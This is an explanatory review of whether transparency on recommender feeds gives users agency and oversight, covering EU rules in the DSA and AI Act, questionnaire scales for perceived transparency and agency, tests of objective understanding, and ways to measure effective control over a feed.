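# Testing whether transparency gives people agency and oversight on recommender and media platforms

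## The question and the three claims it can mean

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person, such as videos, songs, products, news stories or posts, from a collection too large to look through. It uses records of what that person and others have watched, bought, liked or skipped, and often features of the items themselves. The most familiar result is a ranked feed, a list ordered by the system's scores, which determine what the person sees first and what they never reach. European policy rests in part on the idea that people who can see how such a system works are better able to steer it and to notice when it goes wrong. Researchers have tested different versions of that idea with questionnaires, in experiments and on live platforms, and the interpretation of their results depends heavily on which version they tested.

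An invented video app scores each clip by adding 0.6 times the predicted chance that the viewer finishes it, 0.3 times the predicted chance that she shares it, and 0.1 times a freshness value between 0 and 1. A cooking clip with the values 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.55, and a news clip with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 scores 0.48, so the app ranks the cooking clip first. The company can tell the viewer that it uses her viewing history, that finishing counts for six times as much as freshness, or that she can use a setting to give freshness more weight. Transparency covers all information about what the recommender uses, how it ranks and how someone can change it.

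None of that information changes the order of the clips. If the viewer finds the setting and the weights become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the news clip scores 0.60 and the cooking clip 0.34, which reverses their order. The setting made that change, and the information at most helped her find the setting and guess what it would do. Real systems have far more inputs, and machine learning usually fits the weights, but knowing how they rank items still doesn't change the ranking.

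### Where the assumption comes from

On 8 April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent group set up by the European Commission, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The guidelines list "human agency and oversight" and "transparency" as two of seven separate requirements, so in principle a system could meet either without the other. But the group linked them by asking, under agency, that users get the knowledge and tools to understand a system and make informed decisions about it. The link is sensible, but it may be only a guess. In *Insights in the way A.I. transparency influences human agency and human oversight*, a master's thesis with a survey of 149 people, Hooimeijer (2023) remarked that it was unclear whether the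 guidelines came from research or from assumptions.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, turned part of the idea into legal duties. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) call it the first supranational regulation on the transparency and controllability of recommenders, and say it aims to empower users. According to a European Parliament summary, the rules on recommender parameters are likewise meant to improve the information users get and any choices they make.

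The disclosure duty is in Article 27, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Article 27 Recommender system transparency*. A platform that uses recommenders must set out their "main parameters" in its terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language, along with any options users have to modify or influence those parameters. It must explain why it suggests certain information to the user, including at least the most significant criteria. According to *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, it must also cover the relative importance of the parameters, which can include watch history, time spent, location and user ratings. The duty leaves out search engines and does not extend to every parameter, according to the same guide. Article 19 also exempts micro and small enterprises. Article 27 applies to all online platforms above that size,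 not only the very large ones, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, noted.

The clause about options says "any", so a platform that offers no options has none to describe. Article 38 adds a requirement for very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must provide, for each of their recommenders, at least one option "not based on profiling" (Prighter, *Article 38 Recommender systems*). Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance her interests or behaviour. The alternative feed might sort by date or by general popularity. A viewer who dislikes her personalised feed can therefore switch to another, but switching does not let her fix the personalised one. Neither article requires a platform to show that anyone read the terms, understood them or ended up with a feed closer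 to what they wanted.

The legal text on oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's product-safety law for artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended to 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people an organisation assigns to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and to disregard or reverse the output or halt the system. These requirements concern assigned overseers and do not address people scrolling through a feed.

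An ordinary feed also falls outside Article 14, at least on the Commission's current reading, because the article applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product or safety component covered by the product laws in Annex I, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The closest entry in Annex III, point 8(b), covers systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, and only where people are directly exposed to the output. People are directly exposed to a social media feed, but an ordinary feed isn't intended to influence votes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a general recommender that also carries political content. Such a recommender may influence opinions, but to count as high-risk under this point it must be directed at electoral influence,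 "not merely be incidentally capable of it". A recommender for targeting political advertisements does count, and one intended for another listed use, such as recruitment, could also be high-risk.

*Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), welcomed the draft's clarity but asked the Commission to name a further category: recommenders specifically tuned to prioritise, suppress or amplify electoral content. Such a system is neither a general feed nor an advertising tool, and the draft's examples leave its status unclear. EPD expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

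Even for high-risk systems, the duties do not apply yet. Under this year's amendments, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A high-risk system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The AI Act's transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since August 2026. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) lists these as covering chatbots, machine-readable marks, notices about emotion recognition, and labels on deepfakes and certain AI-generated text. They do not cover how a feed ranks content. The law therefore gives users of ordinary feeds information and, on the largest services, a way to opt out, but the rules that spell out what human oversight involves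 mostly do not cover feeds.

### Who does the overseeing

Oversight means noticing that a system is behaving wrongly and then stopping, correcting or reporting it. Users, moderators and auditors can all do some of this for a feed, but they need different information.

A user directs her own feed and knows better than anyone what she wanted to see, but she sees only that one feed. Suppose a fault in the invented app halves the reach of clips from one region. A viewer elsewhere still gets a full screen of plausible clips and can't tell that any are missing, however good the explanation beside each clip. She can adjust her settings, which may give her two things that people often confuse. Perceived agency is her feeling of directing what she sees. Effective control is how far her actions change the feed in the direction she intended. A slider with no connection to the ranking could raise her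 perceived agency but would give her no effective control.

People who report or moderate content deal with one item at a time. A user flags a threatening post, and a moderator decides whether it breaks the rules. Knowing the ranking weights adds little to that decision, though it might help the moderator see which flagged posts are about to reach a large audience. Removing the post doesn't change the ranking weights, so if they favour threatening posts, the next one will rise in the same way.

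Auditors, regulators and outside researchers can look across many accounts, and could find the regional fault by comparing reach before and after it began. The DSA gives them more access than it gives users. Very large services must include their algorithms in assessments of systemic risk, as Freshfields set out. They must also open data to regulators and vetted researchers and undergo an independent audit every year. Verfassungsblog described researcher access as a further layer of scrutiny and a resource for auditors. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024), a study of the DSA's transparency rules, places most emphasis on this kind of oversight. It argues that the rules will have their effect through the bodies that apply them, and that "vertical transparency", disclosure to supervisors rather than the public, reveals the aggregate risks of social media recommenders. Auditors don't know what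 a user was looking for, so they can detect a skewed feed more easily than a feed the user didn't want.

Users, moderators and auditors also need the time, skill and authority to act on what they find. Because these groups differ, a study in which explanations made viewers feel in charge supports conclusions about users, but not about whether moderators or auditors would catch more faults.

### Association, cause and mechanism

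"Transparency gives people agency" can mean that the two occur together, that transparency causes agency, or that it does so through a particular intermediate step. Testing any of these claims requires a measure of agency. Researchers treat agency as a latent construct, which means they infer it from answers to several questions because they can't observe it directly. A questionnaire might include items such as "I decide what this app shows me" and "I can change my feed when I want to", each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The answer to any single item is partly noise, from a misread word or a recent annoyance, so researchers use the variation that the items share as the measure of agency. But "agency" is a label the researchers chose, and the answers would vary together just as much if people were really reporting how much they liked the app.

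The association claim, the most modest of the three, is that people who find their feed clearer also tend to feel more in charge of it. A single survey can support this if its scales for clarity and control measure different things and enough people respond to distinguish the correlation from chance. Hooimeijer reported such an association.

Such a correlation can appear even when transparency has no effect. In a hypothetical survey of 200 users, 100 are experienced with apps and 100 are novices. Of the experienced users, 80 find the feed clear, as do 20 of the novices. Three quarters of the experienced users and one quarter of the novices feel in charge, and within each group these shares are the same whether or not people find the feed clear. Overall, 65 of the 100 people who find the feed clear feel in charge (60 experienced users and 5 novices), compared with 35 of the 100 who find it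 unclear (15 and 20). The survey shows a gap of 30 percentage points, though clarity caused none of it. Experience is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. The gap disappears when researchers compare people with equal experience, but they can do that only if they asked about experience. Causation may also run in the opposite direction, since people who feel in charge may explore the settings more and come to find the system clear.

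The causal claim is that giving people the information changes their agency. For example, viewers whose app shows a notice explaining why each clip is there would feel more in charge than they would have without it. The standard test is randomisation, where chance decides who gets the notice. The two groups are then alike on average in experience, age, fondness for the app and everything nobody measured. Small groups can still differ by luck, but if agency differs by more than luck would explain, the notice caused the difference. The case for a rule like Article 27 depends on this causal claim and not merely on an association, because lawmakers can make platforms publish information but can't change whether users are the kind of people who find feeds clear.

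Randomizing who gets a notice shows only the effect of that notice on those people, for the outcome the researcher measured. If the researcher measured it with a questionnaire, the result concerns perceived agency and does not show whether people have effective control.

The mechanism claim adds the route. For example: the notice makes viewers feel more in charge because it helps them understand the ranking. Understanding would then be a mediator, a variable through which the cause produces its effect. Article 14 contains a version of this for oversight, since it puts a proper understanding of the system alongside the ability to detect its anomalies. As a diagram, the claim is a chain:

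notice → understanding → agency

A realistic picture needs two additions. The first is an arrow from the notice straight to agency, which stands for every route that bypasses understanding. Viewers may, for instance, take the notice as a sign of respect and feel better about the app without having learned anything. The second is experience, placed above the chain, with one arrow to understanding and another to agency. Randomising the notice ensures that no arrow runs into it, but the arrows from experience remain. A finding that the viewers with the best understanding also report the most agency is therefore still only a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment.

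Support for the mechanism requires evidence of two effects. First, the notice must raise objective understanding, which a researcher can check by asking viewers to predict what the app will show. Second, understanding must itself affect agency. The better evidence for the second effect is a separate experiment that varies understanding. Without one, the researcher has to measure the likely confounders and argue that none is missing, and others can always dispute that argument.

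A notice with no information should do little if transparency works by improving viewers' understanding. But if it works by making them feel respected, an empty notice might work as well as an honest one, and a platform could make viewers feel more in charge without giving them more say over what they see.

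## Transparency and how to measure it

Whether an empty notice makes an app more transparent depends on how a study defines transparency. Some researchers look at what information a platform offers, and others at whether people notice it. Still others ask people how clear the system seems, or test whether they understand it correctly. A "why you are seeing this" label can count as transparent by one of these measures but not by another.

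TikTok began rolling out a label of this kind in December 2022. The company wanted to help people understand why it had recommended a particular video, according to the announcement in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*. The label sits behind a question-mark icon, Dazed magazine reported. TikTok offers the information to everyone, but viewers read it only if they notice the icon and open it.

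A viewer can read a label and still find it unclear. If the label in the invented video app read "ranked by completion-weighted engagement", many viewers would notice it but not understand it. A label can also be clear but false. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, report that an account that had never commented on anything got the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos. A viewer who believed that label would think she knew why she was seeing those videos, and she might stop commenting in order to change her feed. Because the figure comes from one account, it shows that such labels can be badly wrong but not how often they are.

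People can also skip steps. After months of use, someone may work out that an app favours clips she watches to the end, even though the app never disclosed this in a label. Someone else may feel that the app is clear without opening a label.

Researchers can inspect a platform to see what transparency features it offers. To find out who noticed them, they can log who opened a label or use a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants took in what the experimenter varied. Researchers measure perceived transparency, a person's own rating of how clear the system is to them, with a questionnaire. Measuring objective understanding requires a test with right and wrong answers.

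### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

All of these concern how far people can see into a system. In philosophy, "transparent" can also describe a tool that its user no longer notices, such as a keyboard for a practised typist. Andrada, Clowes and Smart (2022), in *Varieties of Transparency*, call the first kind reflective transparency and the second transparency-in-use.

They divide reflective transparency into three types by what people see. Information transparency covers the algorithm, its data and other facts about how the system works. Material transparency covers things like energy use and the labour behind the hardware. Transformational transparency covers what a system does to the people who use it, such as how satellite navigation affects their ability to find their own way. Article 27 of the DSA, which requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender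 systems, concerns information transparency.

A system can have a lot of transparency-in-use and very little reflective transparency. Andrada and colleagues give the example of EdgeRank, the Facebook algorithm that determined which posts people saw. Users interacted fluently with their friends, but the ranking was practically invisible to them and they had few ways to customise it. A navigation app should be transparent-in-use while someone is driving, because interruptions could be dangerous, but it can explain its routes when they are planning the trip.

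The paper connects this to two kinds of agency. Basic agency is the capacity to act, and transparency-in-use supports it. Strong agency is the capacity to reflect on one's projects and regulate them over time, and it requires reflective transparency when a project involves changing how one uses a technology. Too much information at the wrong moment can inhibit basic agency. The paper doesn't insist that its distinction between basic and strong agency is correct, and it makes a conceptual argument without testing it on users. Still, the argument suggests that a label could help people rethink their feed while making the feed more annoying to use.

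It also suggests that answers to questionnaires can be ambiguous. A person who agrees that an app is "clear" may mean that she knows why it shows her certain videos, or only that she never has to think about how to use it.

### One question or thirteen

A common measure of perceived transparency is one sentence: "I understood why the items were recommended to me." It comes from ResQue, a questionnaire presented in *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems* (Pu, Chen and Hu, 2011). They surveyed 239 people, mostly students, about sites such as Amazon and YouTube, and produced a final set of 32 items on 15 constructs. Researchers use Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the answers to a scale's items vary together more closely, to judge how much of a score is noise. ResQue's three control items have an alpha of 0.855, but there is no figure for transparency because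 alpha can't be computed for a single item. The transparency item also covers only the reasons for recommendations, and leaves out what data the system uses and how to change what it shows.

Hellmann, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2022), in *Development of an Instrument for Measuring Users' Perception of Transparency*, set out to cover more. They first asked six people to explain and sketch how recommenders work, and discussed what was unclear to them. The team turned each question that came up into one or more items and drew others from earlier work on the parts of a recommender and on what people ask about AI, producing 92 candidates. After discussing these, rewording some and removing duplicates, they kept 34.

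They then recruited people in the US and the UK through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Of 192 respondents, they dropped 21 who had failed an attention check, hadn't finished or had answered suspiciously, which left 171. Each respondent picked one of five services where they had an account (Amazon, Spotify, Netflix, Tripadvisor or Booking). They browsed it, chose something they would buy or consume, and rated the questionnaire items from 1 to 5.

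The team then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, without the researcher specifying the groups in advance. Each item has a loading on each group, or factor, that measures how strongly the two are related. Over five rounds, the team removed 13 items whose loadings were weak or spread over several factors, leaving 21 items in six factors.

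In a confirmatory factor analysis, by contrast, the researcher specifies which items belong to which factor and checks how well that arrangement reproduces the relationships in the data. At this stage the team removed eight more items with low loadings. Two factors went with them, because they did not load on an overall transparency factor. That left 13 items in four factors:

| Factor | Items | Example | Alpha |
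| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 3 | "I understood what data was used by the system to infer my preferences" | 0.842 |
| Output | 3 | "I understood why the items were recommended to me" | 0.801 |
| Functionality | 5 | "The system provided information about how my preferences were inferred" | 0.847 |
| Interaction | 2 | "I know what needs to be changed in order to get better recommendations" | 0.888 |

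The example item for the output factor is the old ResQue item. Its loading is 0.771, so it shares about 59% of its variance (0.771²) with that factor. The other 41% is noise or specific to that item. The output factor correlates at only 0.35 with the interaction factor, so researchers who use the ResQue item alone learn little about whether people think they know how to change their recommendations.

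### What the fit statistics mean

The 13 items yield 91 variances and covariances. A model with four factors under one overall factor estimates 30 quantities from them, which leaves 61 degrees of freedom, or 61 ways in which the model could turn out wrong. Fit statistics summarise how wrong it is. Hellmann and colleagues report these:

| Statistic | Value | What it measures | Common benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
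| Chi-squared | 87.0, p = .016 | Total mismatch between model and data | p above .05 |
| Chi-squared / degrees of freedom | 1.43 | The same mismatch, relative to the 61 degrees of freedom | Below 2 or 3 |
| CFI | .975 | Improvement over a model in which all items are unrelated | At least .95 |
| TLI | .968 | The same, with a penalty for complexity | At least .95 |
| RMSEA | .050 | Mismatch per degree of freedom, allowing for sample size | At most .06 |
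| SRMR | .047 | Typical gap between actual and predicted correlations | At most .08 |

The chi-squared test is the only one the model fails. If the model were exactly right, a mismatch at least this large would occur in only 1.6% of samples. Researchers rarely expect a model of questionnaire answers to be exactly right, so they usually give more weight to measures of approximate fit. The fit is good by these measures. RMSEA, for instance, is the square root of (87.0 − 61) / (61 × 170), which is 0.050. But the researchers chose the factor names, such as "agency", and good fit does not show that those names are right.

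A more serious problem is that the paper describes only one sample, so both analyses used the same 171 people. The target was 170, which would give five respondents for each of the 34 items.

The 34 items form 561 pairs. If no two items were related, about 28 of those pairs would still show a correlation that passes the usual 5% threshold by chance. An exploratory analysis picks up these chance correlations along with the real patterns, and a confirmatory analysis of the same answers will find them again. The team also used the confirmatory stage to remove weak items, which tends to improve the fit further. A second sample would show whether the four factors hold up, because new respondents would produce different chance correlations. Splitting the existing sample would have left only about 85 people in each half, which is uncomfortably few for 34 items. The four factors are plausible and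 each has a good alpha, but the fit figures probably overstate somewhat how well the model fits. The authors call the study a first iteration.

Four of the five functionality items begin with "The system provided information", so they measure what respondents noticed, while most of the other items measure what they understood. Hellmann and colleagues wanted both, because people have to perceive information before they can interpret it. But a total score mixes noticing information with feeling that it is clear, and the interaction items come close to questions about control. Researchers who want to know which of these changed should report each factor separately, and should also report the functionality items individually.

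### The TechTra Scales

*Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) presents a questionnaire intended to work for any technology. It has two scales, each with ten items rated from 1 to 7. TechTra-P measures perceived transparency with items such as "It seems transparent to me how the technological product works". TechTra-N measures how much transparency people want, using the same items but beginning with "It should be transparent to me". Researchers can therefore compare how much transparency people want with how much they perceive.

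The authors used earlier research to derive nine facets of transparency, including how a product works, why it behaves as it does and what data it uses. They wrote two items for each facet and added three general ones. In an online study, 191 people rated a washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot on all 21 items. The authors then selected items using principal component analysis, which condenses many items into a few weighted sums, along with other item statistics and participants' comments. They dropped the general items and those about errors, and kept one or two for each remaining facet.

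People rated the washing machine as the most transparent and the chatbot as the least, and they wanted transparency most from the chatbot. Across all three products, the average rating was 6.00 for knowing how to use the product but only 3.42 for knowing what personal data it uses. This difference resembles the gap between transparency-in-use and reflective transparency, and averaging all ten items hides it. In a second study, 23 professionals who design or test user interfaces reviewed the scales, and open questions were added as a result. In all three studies, how transparent people found a product was almost unrelated to how much transparency they wanted from it, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.14.

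The third study tested whether TechTra-P scores change when a technology explains itself. In a laboratory, 73 people talked to a humanoid robot called Pepper, which estimated their age and recognised a plant they held up. Pepper explained how it had done these things to some participants, chosen at random, but not to the others. The average rating was 4.69 with the explanation and 3.96 without it, a difference of just over half a standard deviation (p = .018). The researchers had excluded six people who failed both manipulation checks, so the result is closer to the effect of noticing an explanation than of being offered one.

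A person in the next room controlled Pepper and produced its age estimates by adding one year to the age each participant had given on a form. Pepper's explanation of how it estimated ages therefore described a process that never took place, but it still raised perceived transparency. One participant wrote that Pepper had "precisely explained how he managed to do so". The scale is meant to measure perceptions, and Hein and colleagues say it does not show whether a technology conveys an accurate picture of itself. They recommend adding questions that test knowledge.

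TechTra-P remained reliable in new samples, with alphas of 0.87 and 0.91, and the robot study showed that its scores respond to a change in design. Hellmann and colleagues could not show this for their questionnaire because they surveyed people about existing services. However, Hein and colleagues report no confirmatory factor analysis for TechTra-P, and they list recommendation algorithms among the uses still to be tested. For a study of feeds, the Hellmann items are a better fit, though they still need to be tested on a new sample.

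### Testing what people understand

A test of objective understanding needs questions with known answers. In the invented video app, the cooking clip scored 0.55 and the news clip 0.48, with weights of 0.6 for finishing, 0.3 for sharing and 0.1 for freshness. A prediction question gives viewers the values for both clips and asks which comes first. A counterfactual question asks what would change the order. A viewer who has understood the weights will choose finishing, because raising the news clip's chance of being finished from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts its score to 0.60 and puts it first. Raising its chance of being shared by the same amount lifts the score only to 0.54, which leaves the clip second.

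Waterschoot, Yera Toledo, Tintarev and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, used both kinds of question in a randomised trial with 271 people. Their system recommended restaurants to a group of five by one of three rules, such as picking the restaurant with the highest total rating. Participants answered two prediction questions, two counterfactual questions and two about whether a given recommendation was correct, and were scored on the share they got right. To measure perceived understanding, the study had participants rate two statements, including "I can predict how the model will behave", before and after these tasks. Explanations raised neither participants' scores nor their perceived understanding, while the rule behind the recommendations affected both.

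A six-question test is coarse. If the two error questions were yes-or-no and the other four had four options each, someone who guessed every answer would get two right on average, a score of 0.33. The three tasks also require different abilities, and Waterschoot and colleagues found it useful to analyse them separately. Spotting a wrong recommendation is the task closest to oversight, and a combined score could hide a failure there.

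Other studies test whether people understood and remembered the explanation. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), participants answered eight multiple-choice questions over four trials, each time after the explanation had disappeared. The paper acknowledges that the scores reflect memory as well as comprehension. Such a quiz also can't detect a false explanation. A TikTok viewer who correctly recalled "You commented on similar videos" would get full marks even if she had never commented on one.

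Perceived and objective understanding can differ because people are poor judges of what they know. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises their work, in which people felt they knew how things like zippers and bicycles worked until they had to explain them in detail. It also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI model after reading explanations of it, but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. Explanations are especially easy to misread when people struggle to spot what is missing from them, according to *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025). A short label on a video fits that description because it gives one reason and leaves out the others.

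Ratings and test scores can also differ for reasons other than an illusion of being informed. Noise in either measure lowers their correlation. Suppose the true correlation between feeling informed and being informed is 0.5, and that 80% of the variation in ratings and 60% of the variation in test scores reflects real differences between people. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.35. The two measures may also cover different things, such as when the rating is about the app in general and the test is about freshness. A fair comparison needs a reliable test and a rating about the same part of the system.

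Researchers usually don't know a commercial platform's ranking weights, so they can't check people's understanding against them. They can still ask people to predict what their feed will show next and compare the predictions with what appears. But a viewer who has just seen ten cooking clips may correctly predict more of them without knowing anything about the ranking. Counterfactual questions are better at detecting this, and to score them researchers must be able to change something, such as a setting or a test account's viewing history, and see what the feed then shows.

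## Agency and how to measure it

A viewer can answer every counterfactual question about the invented video app correctly and still be unable to use what she knows. She may realise that giving freshness more weight would put the news clip first, but if the app has no freshness setting, the cooking clip stays on top. To study agency, researchers ask people how much control they feel they have, record which settings they use, and check whether the feed changes the way they wanted. The results often differ because each method measures something different.

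Asking people whether they feel in control measures perceived agency, and checking whether their choices change the feed measures effective control. Counting how often people use settings and buttons measures only the use of controls, which may have no effect on the feed.

Suppose the app adds a slider for "more news", but a programmer forgets to connect it to the ranking. A viewer moves it to the maximum. Four of the next ten clips are news, as they would have been anyway, and she concludes that the slider works. She feels in charge and the log records that she used a control, but her effective control is zero. *The Illusion of Control* reports that such placebo controls made viewers more satisfied, though *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect.

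Another viewer leaves cooking clips running while she washes up. The app counts each clip as finished, and her feed fills with cooking. She has changed her feed a great deal without touching a setting or realizing it. This is influence but not effective control, because she didn't intend the change.

Something similar may happen on real platforms. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) found that Facebook users often believed stories were missing because friends had chosen to exclude them, not because of the news feed algorithm. A user could have caused the gap herself by no longer clicking on a friend's posts, and still blamed the friend. The study also found that participants used Facebook more actively and felt more in control overall two to six months after learning about the algorithm. This result concerns perceived agency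 and doesn't show whether users had more effective control.

### Why opacity might reduce autonomy

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that people lose agency when they can't see how a system works. He imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that handles all applications for government jobs. No team of humans or rival program would choose better candidates, rejected applicants can ask for a decision by other means, and the public trusts it. But applicants don't know how it weighs their answers, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to go on an exchange, stay in the student union or take an extra maths credit.

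The argument has four premises:

1. A system is opaque to someone to the extent that she can't grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes, which means knowing what would change them and how.
2. Without those explanations, she lacks reliable ways to predict and influence the outcomes.
3. When the outcomes are life-changing, this prevents her from effectively shaping her life according to her goals.
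4. The ability to shape one's life in this way is autonomy, and autonomy matters morally.

It follows that opacity in life-changing decisions can undermine autonomy even when the system is accurate, fair and open to appeal.

One problem with defining opacity through causal explanations is that many of them are useless. In Vaassen's example, a rejected applicant learns which numbered nodes in the network her application activated. She has a true causal explanation but doesn't know what to do next. He concludes that an explanation must also fit the needs of the person who receives it. The applicant needs a robust pattern, such as "without a degree, almost nobody gets in", and researchers can look for such patterns by varying the inputs and watching the outputs. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues instead that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated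 systems, and that it is better to judge the outcomes. Vaassen accepts that researchers testing a system from outside can mistake correlation for cause, and he leaves the reliability of such testing as an open empirical question.

The step from missing explanations to missing influence also looks doubtful, because people can learn to steer a system by trial and error. Vaassen can reply that someone who has learned what works has grasped the causal pattern, so the system is no longer opaque to her. He does call opacity and not knowing how to manipulate a system "definitionally inseparable". But this makes the premise true by definition, so it is no evidence that a label or a page of terms will help anyone steer. Knowledge also doesn't guarantee influence. In *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*, 47 master's students requested their data from platforms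 such as Facebook and TikTok and kept diaries about it. The researchers coded 159 requests for agency and grouped them into abilities to see, understand and act. They concluded that information and understanding are not enough if people can't correct or refuse what the system does. The students were taking a course on data and privacy, and the study recorded what they wanted without testing what would help.

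The premise about life-changing outcomes is the hardest to apply to feeds. GOV-1 controls every government job, while a badly ranked clip wastes a few seconds of a viewer's time. The argument applies more clearly to a video maker whose income depends on the ranking. For it to apply to viewers, someone would have to show that years of small ranking decisions together shape their lives.

Philosophers also disagree about what autonomy is. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) describes a split between psychological and personal autonomy and combines elements of both. On John Christman's account, which Vaassen discusses, an autonomous person's desires must fit her rational beliefs, but those beliefs needn't be true. A student who reasonably but wrongly thinks political science will help her more than physics could therefore still be autonomous. Vaassen replies that even Christman thinks a manipulator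 threatens someone's autonomy by feeding her distorted information. That reply works better against a platform with false labels than against GOV-1, which gives no reasons but deceives nobody.

Even if we accept all four premises, it's still unclear whether a system should publish its criteria. If GOV-1 rewards debate club membership and students find out, they may join only to improve their chances, which would make membership a worse sign of skill. Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle but argues that withholding explanations can sometimes be justified.

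The autonomy in this argument is much closer to effective control than to perceived agency. A student's confidence about her prospects with GOV-1 would not help her influence it, so a questionnaire alone can't test Vaassen's claim.

### Rating scales

A questionnaire is still the natural way to measure perceived agency. Hsu and colleagues asked people who had browsed a Twitter feed for a minute to rate two statements, "I felt in control" and "The feed was the result of forces I couldn't control", and reverse-scored the second. The two items correlated at only 0.36. The standard formula for a two-item scale gives a reliability of 2 × 0.36 / (1 + 0.36), or about 0.53, so nearly half of the variation in total scores is noise or specific to one item. The items may also measure different things, since someone can feel in control of her scrolling while believing that outside forces filled the feed.

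"In control" can refer to many parts of a service. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) analysed 467 responses that named a specific feature. Recommendations came up most often, in 27% of all responses, and mostly made people feel less in control, as did ads and autoplay. Search, playlists and subscriptions mostly had the opposite effect. Someone who rates her control over "YouTube" may therefore be thinking about ads. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) found that small design changes to TikTok's feed can support users' sense of agency. Participants liked scrolling in pages best, which may help people decide when to stop but doesn't help them choose which videos the app recommends. A study of ranking should therefore ask people specifically about their control over ranking.

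A study can't test whether transparency increases agency if it counts transparency as part of agency. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), participants compared existing recommenders with a prototype. Average perceived control rose from 2.77 to 4.51, and average perceived transparency rose from 2.95 to 4.63. The paper treats both increases as signs of greater agency.

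### Logs of settings used

Logs avoid the problems of wording, but they don't show whether a control worked. In the main experiment by Hsu and colleagues, similar shares of people used the popularity slider whether it worked (32% of 254) or only shuffled the feed (28% of 226).

How often people use controls doesn't by itself show how much agency they have. A viewer may never open the settings because she is happy with her feed, hasn't noticed them or has given up. If she presses "not interested" forty times, her feed may be improving or not changing at all. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built a system for designing feeds on Bluesky, a social network, and had ten people compare three sets of controls. The participants used broad controls to set a direction, buttons on posts to refine the results and filters to remove content. A simple count of clicks would combine these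 different uses. Participants' opinions of the controls depended more on whether they could check and repair the results.

Users choose their own settings, so comparing the feeds of people who use a setting with those of people who don't risks confounding, as *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* notes.

### Matching the feed to a goal

To measure effective control, researchers need to know what a person wanted and what she got. Suppose the invented app shows a viewer 1,000 clips a week, 200 of them about sport, and she wants to cut the sports clips by 30%, to 140. She changes a setting, and the following week she gets 190. She asked for 60 fewer and got 10 fewer, so her goal match is 10/60, or about 0.17. A score of 1 means she got exactly the change she asked for, a score above 1 means the feed changed more than she asked, and a negative score means it changed in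 the opposite direction.

The goal match doesn't show whether the setting caused the change. For that, researchers must estimate how many sports clips she would have seen without it, perhaps by randomly delaying the setting for some of the people who ask for it. Effective control is then the share of the remaining gap that the setting closed:

effective control = (clips without the setting − clips with it) / (clips without the setting − goal)

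| What else happened that week | Sports clips without the setting | With the setting | Effective control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 200 | 190 | 10/60 = 0.17 |
| The football season ended | 190 | 190 | 0/50 = 0 |
| A big tournament began | 220 | 190 | 30/80 = 0.38 |

The viewer gets the same feed, with a goal match of 0.17, in all three cases, but the setting has no effect in one case and closes more than a third of the gap in another. Tests of real platform buttons need the same kind of comparison.

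One viewer is also too few to test the setting. If clips arrived independently, the difference between two such weeks would have a standard deviation of about 18 clips from chance alone, so a fall of 10 would be weak evidence that the setting worked. For an average over 100 viewers, the standard deviation would be about 1.8, and a fall of 10 would be hard to attribute to chance. Researchers must also decide what counts as a sports clip and check that the setting hasn't removed other things the viewer liked.

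Some people can't state a goal, so there is no target number to put into the formula for them. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that research on controls usually assumes that users know what to adjust, but they may only know that "something feels off".

*CTRL-Rec* (2025) evaluates a system that lets people steer recommendations by typing requests, using a test of how controllable the system is in theory and ratings from users of the film site Letterboxd. The users found the recommendations easier to control with typed requests. They rated the value of the ordinary filters at 6.1 out of 7 when they couldn't type requests and 4.2 when they could. The filters had presumably not become worse, so the ratings seem to depend partly on what else is available.

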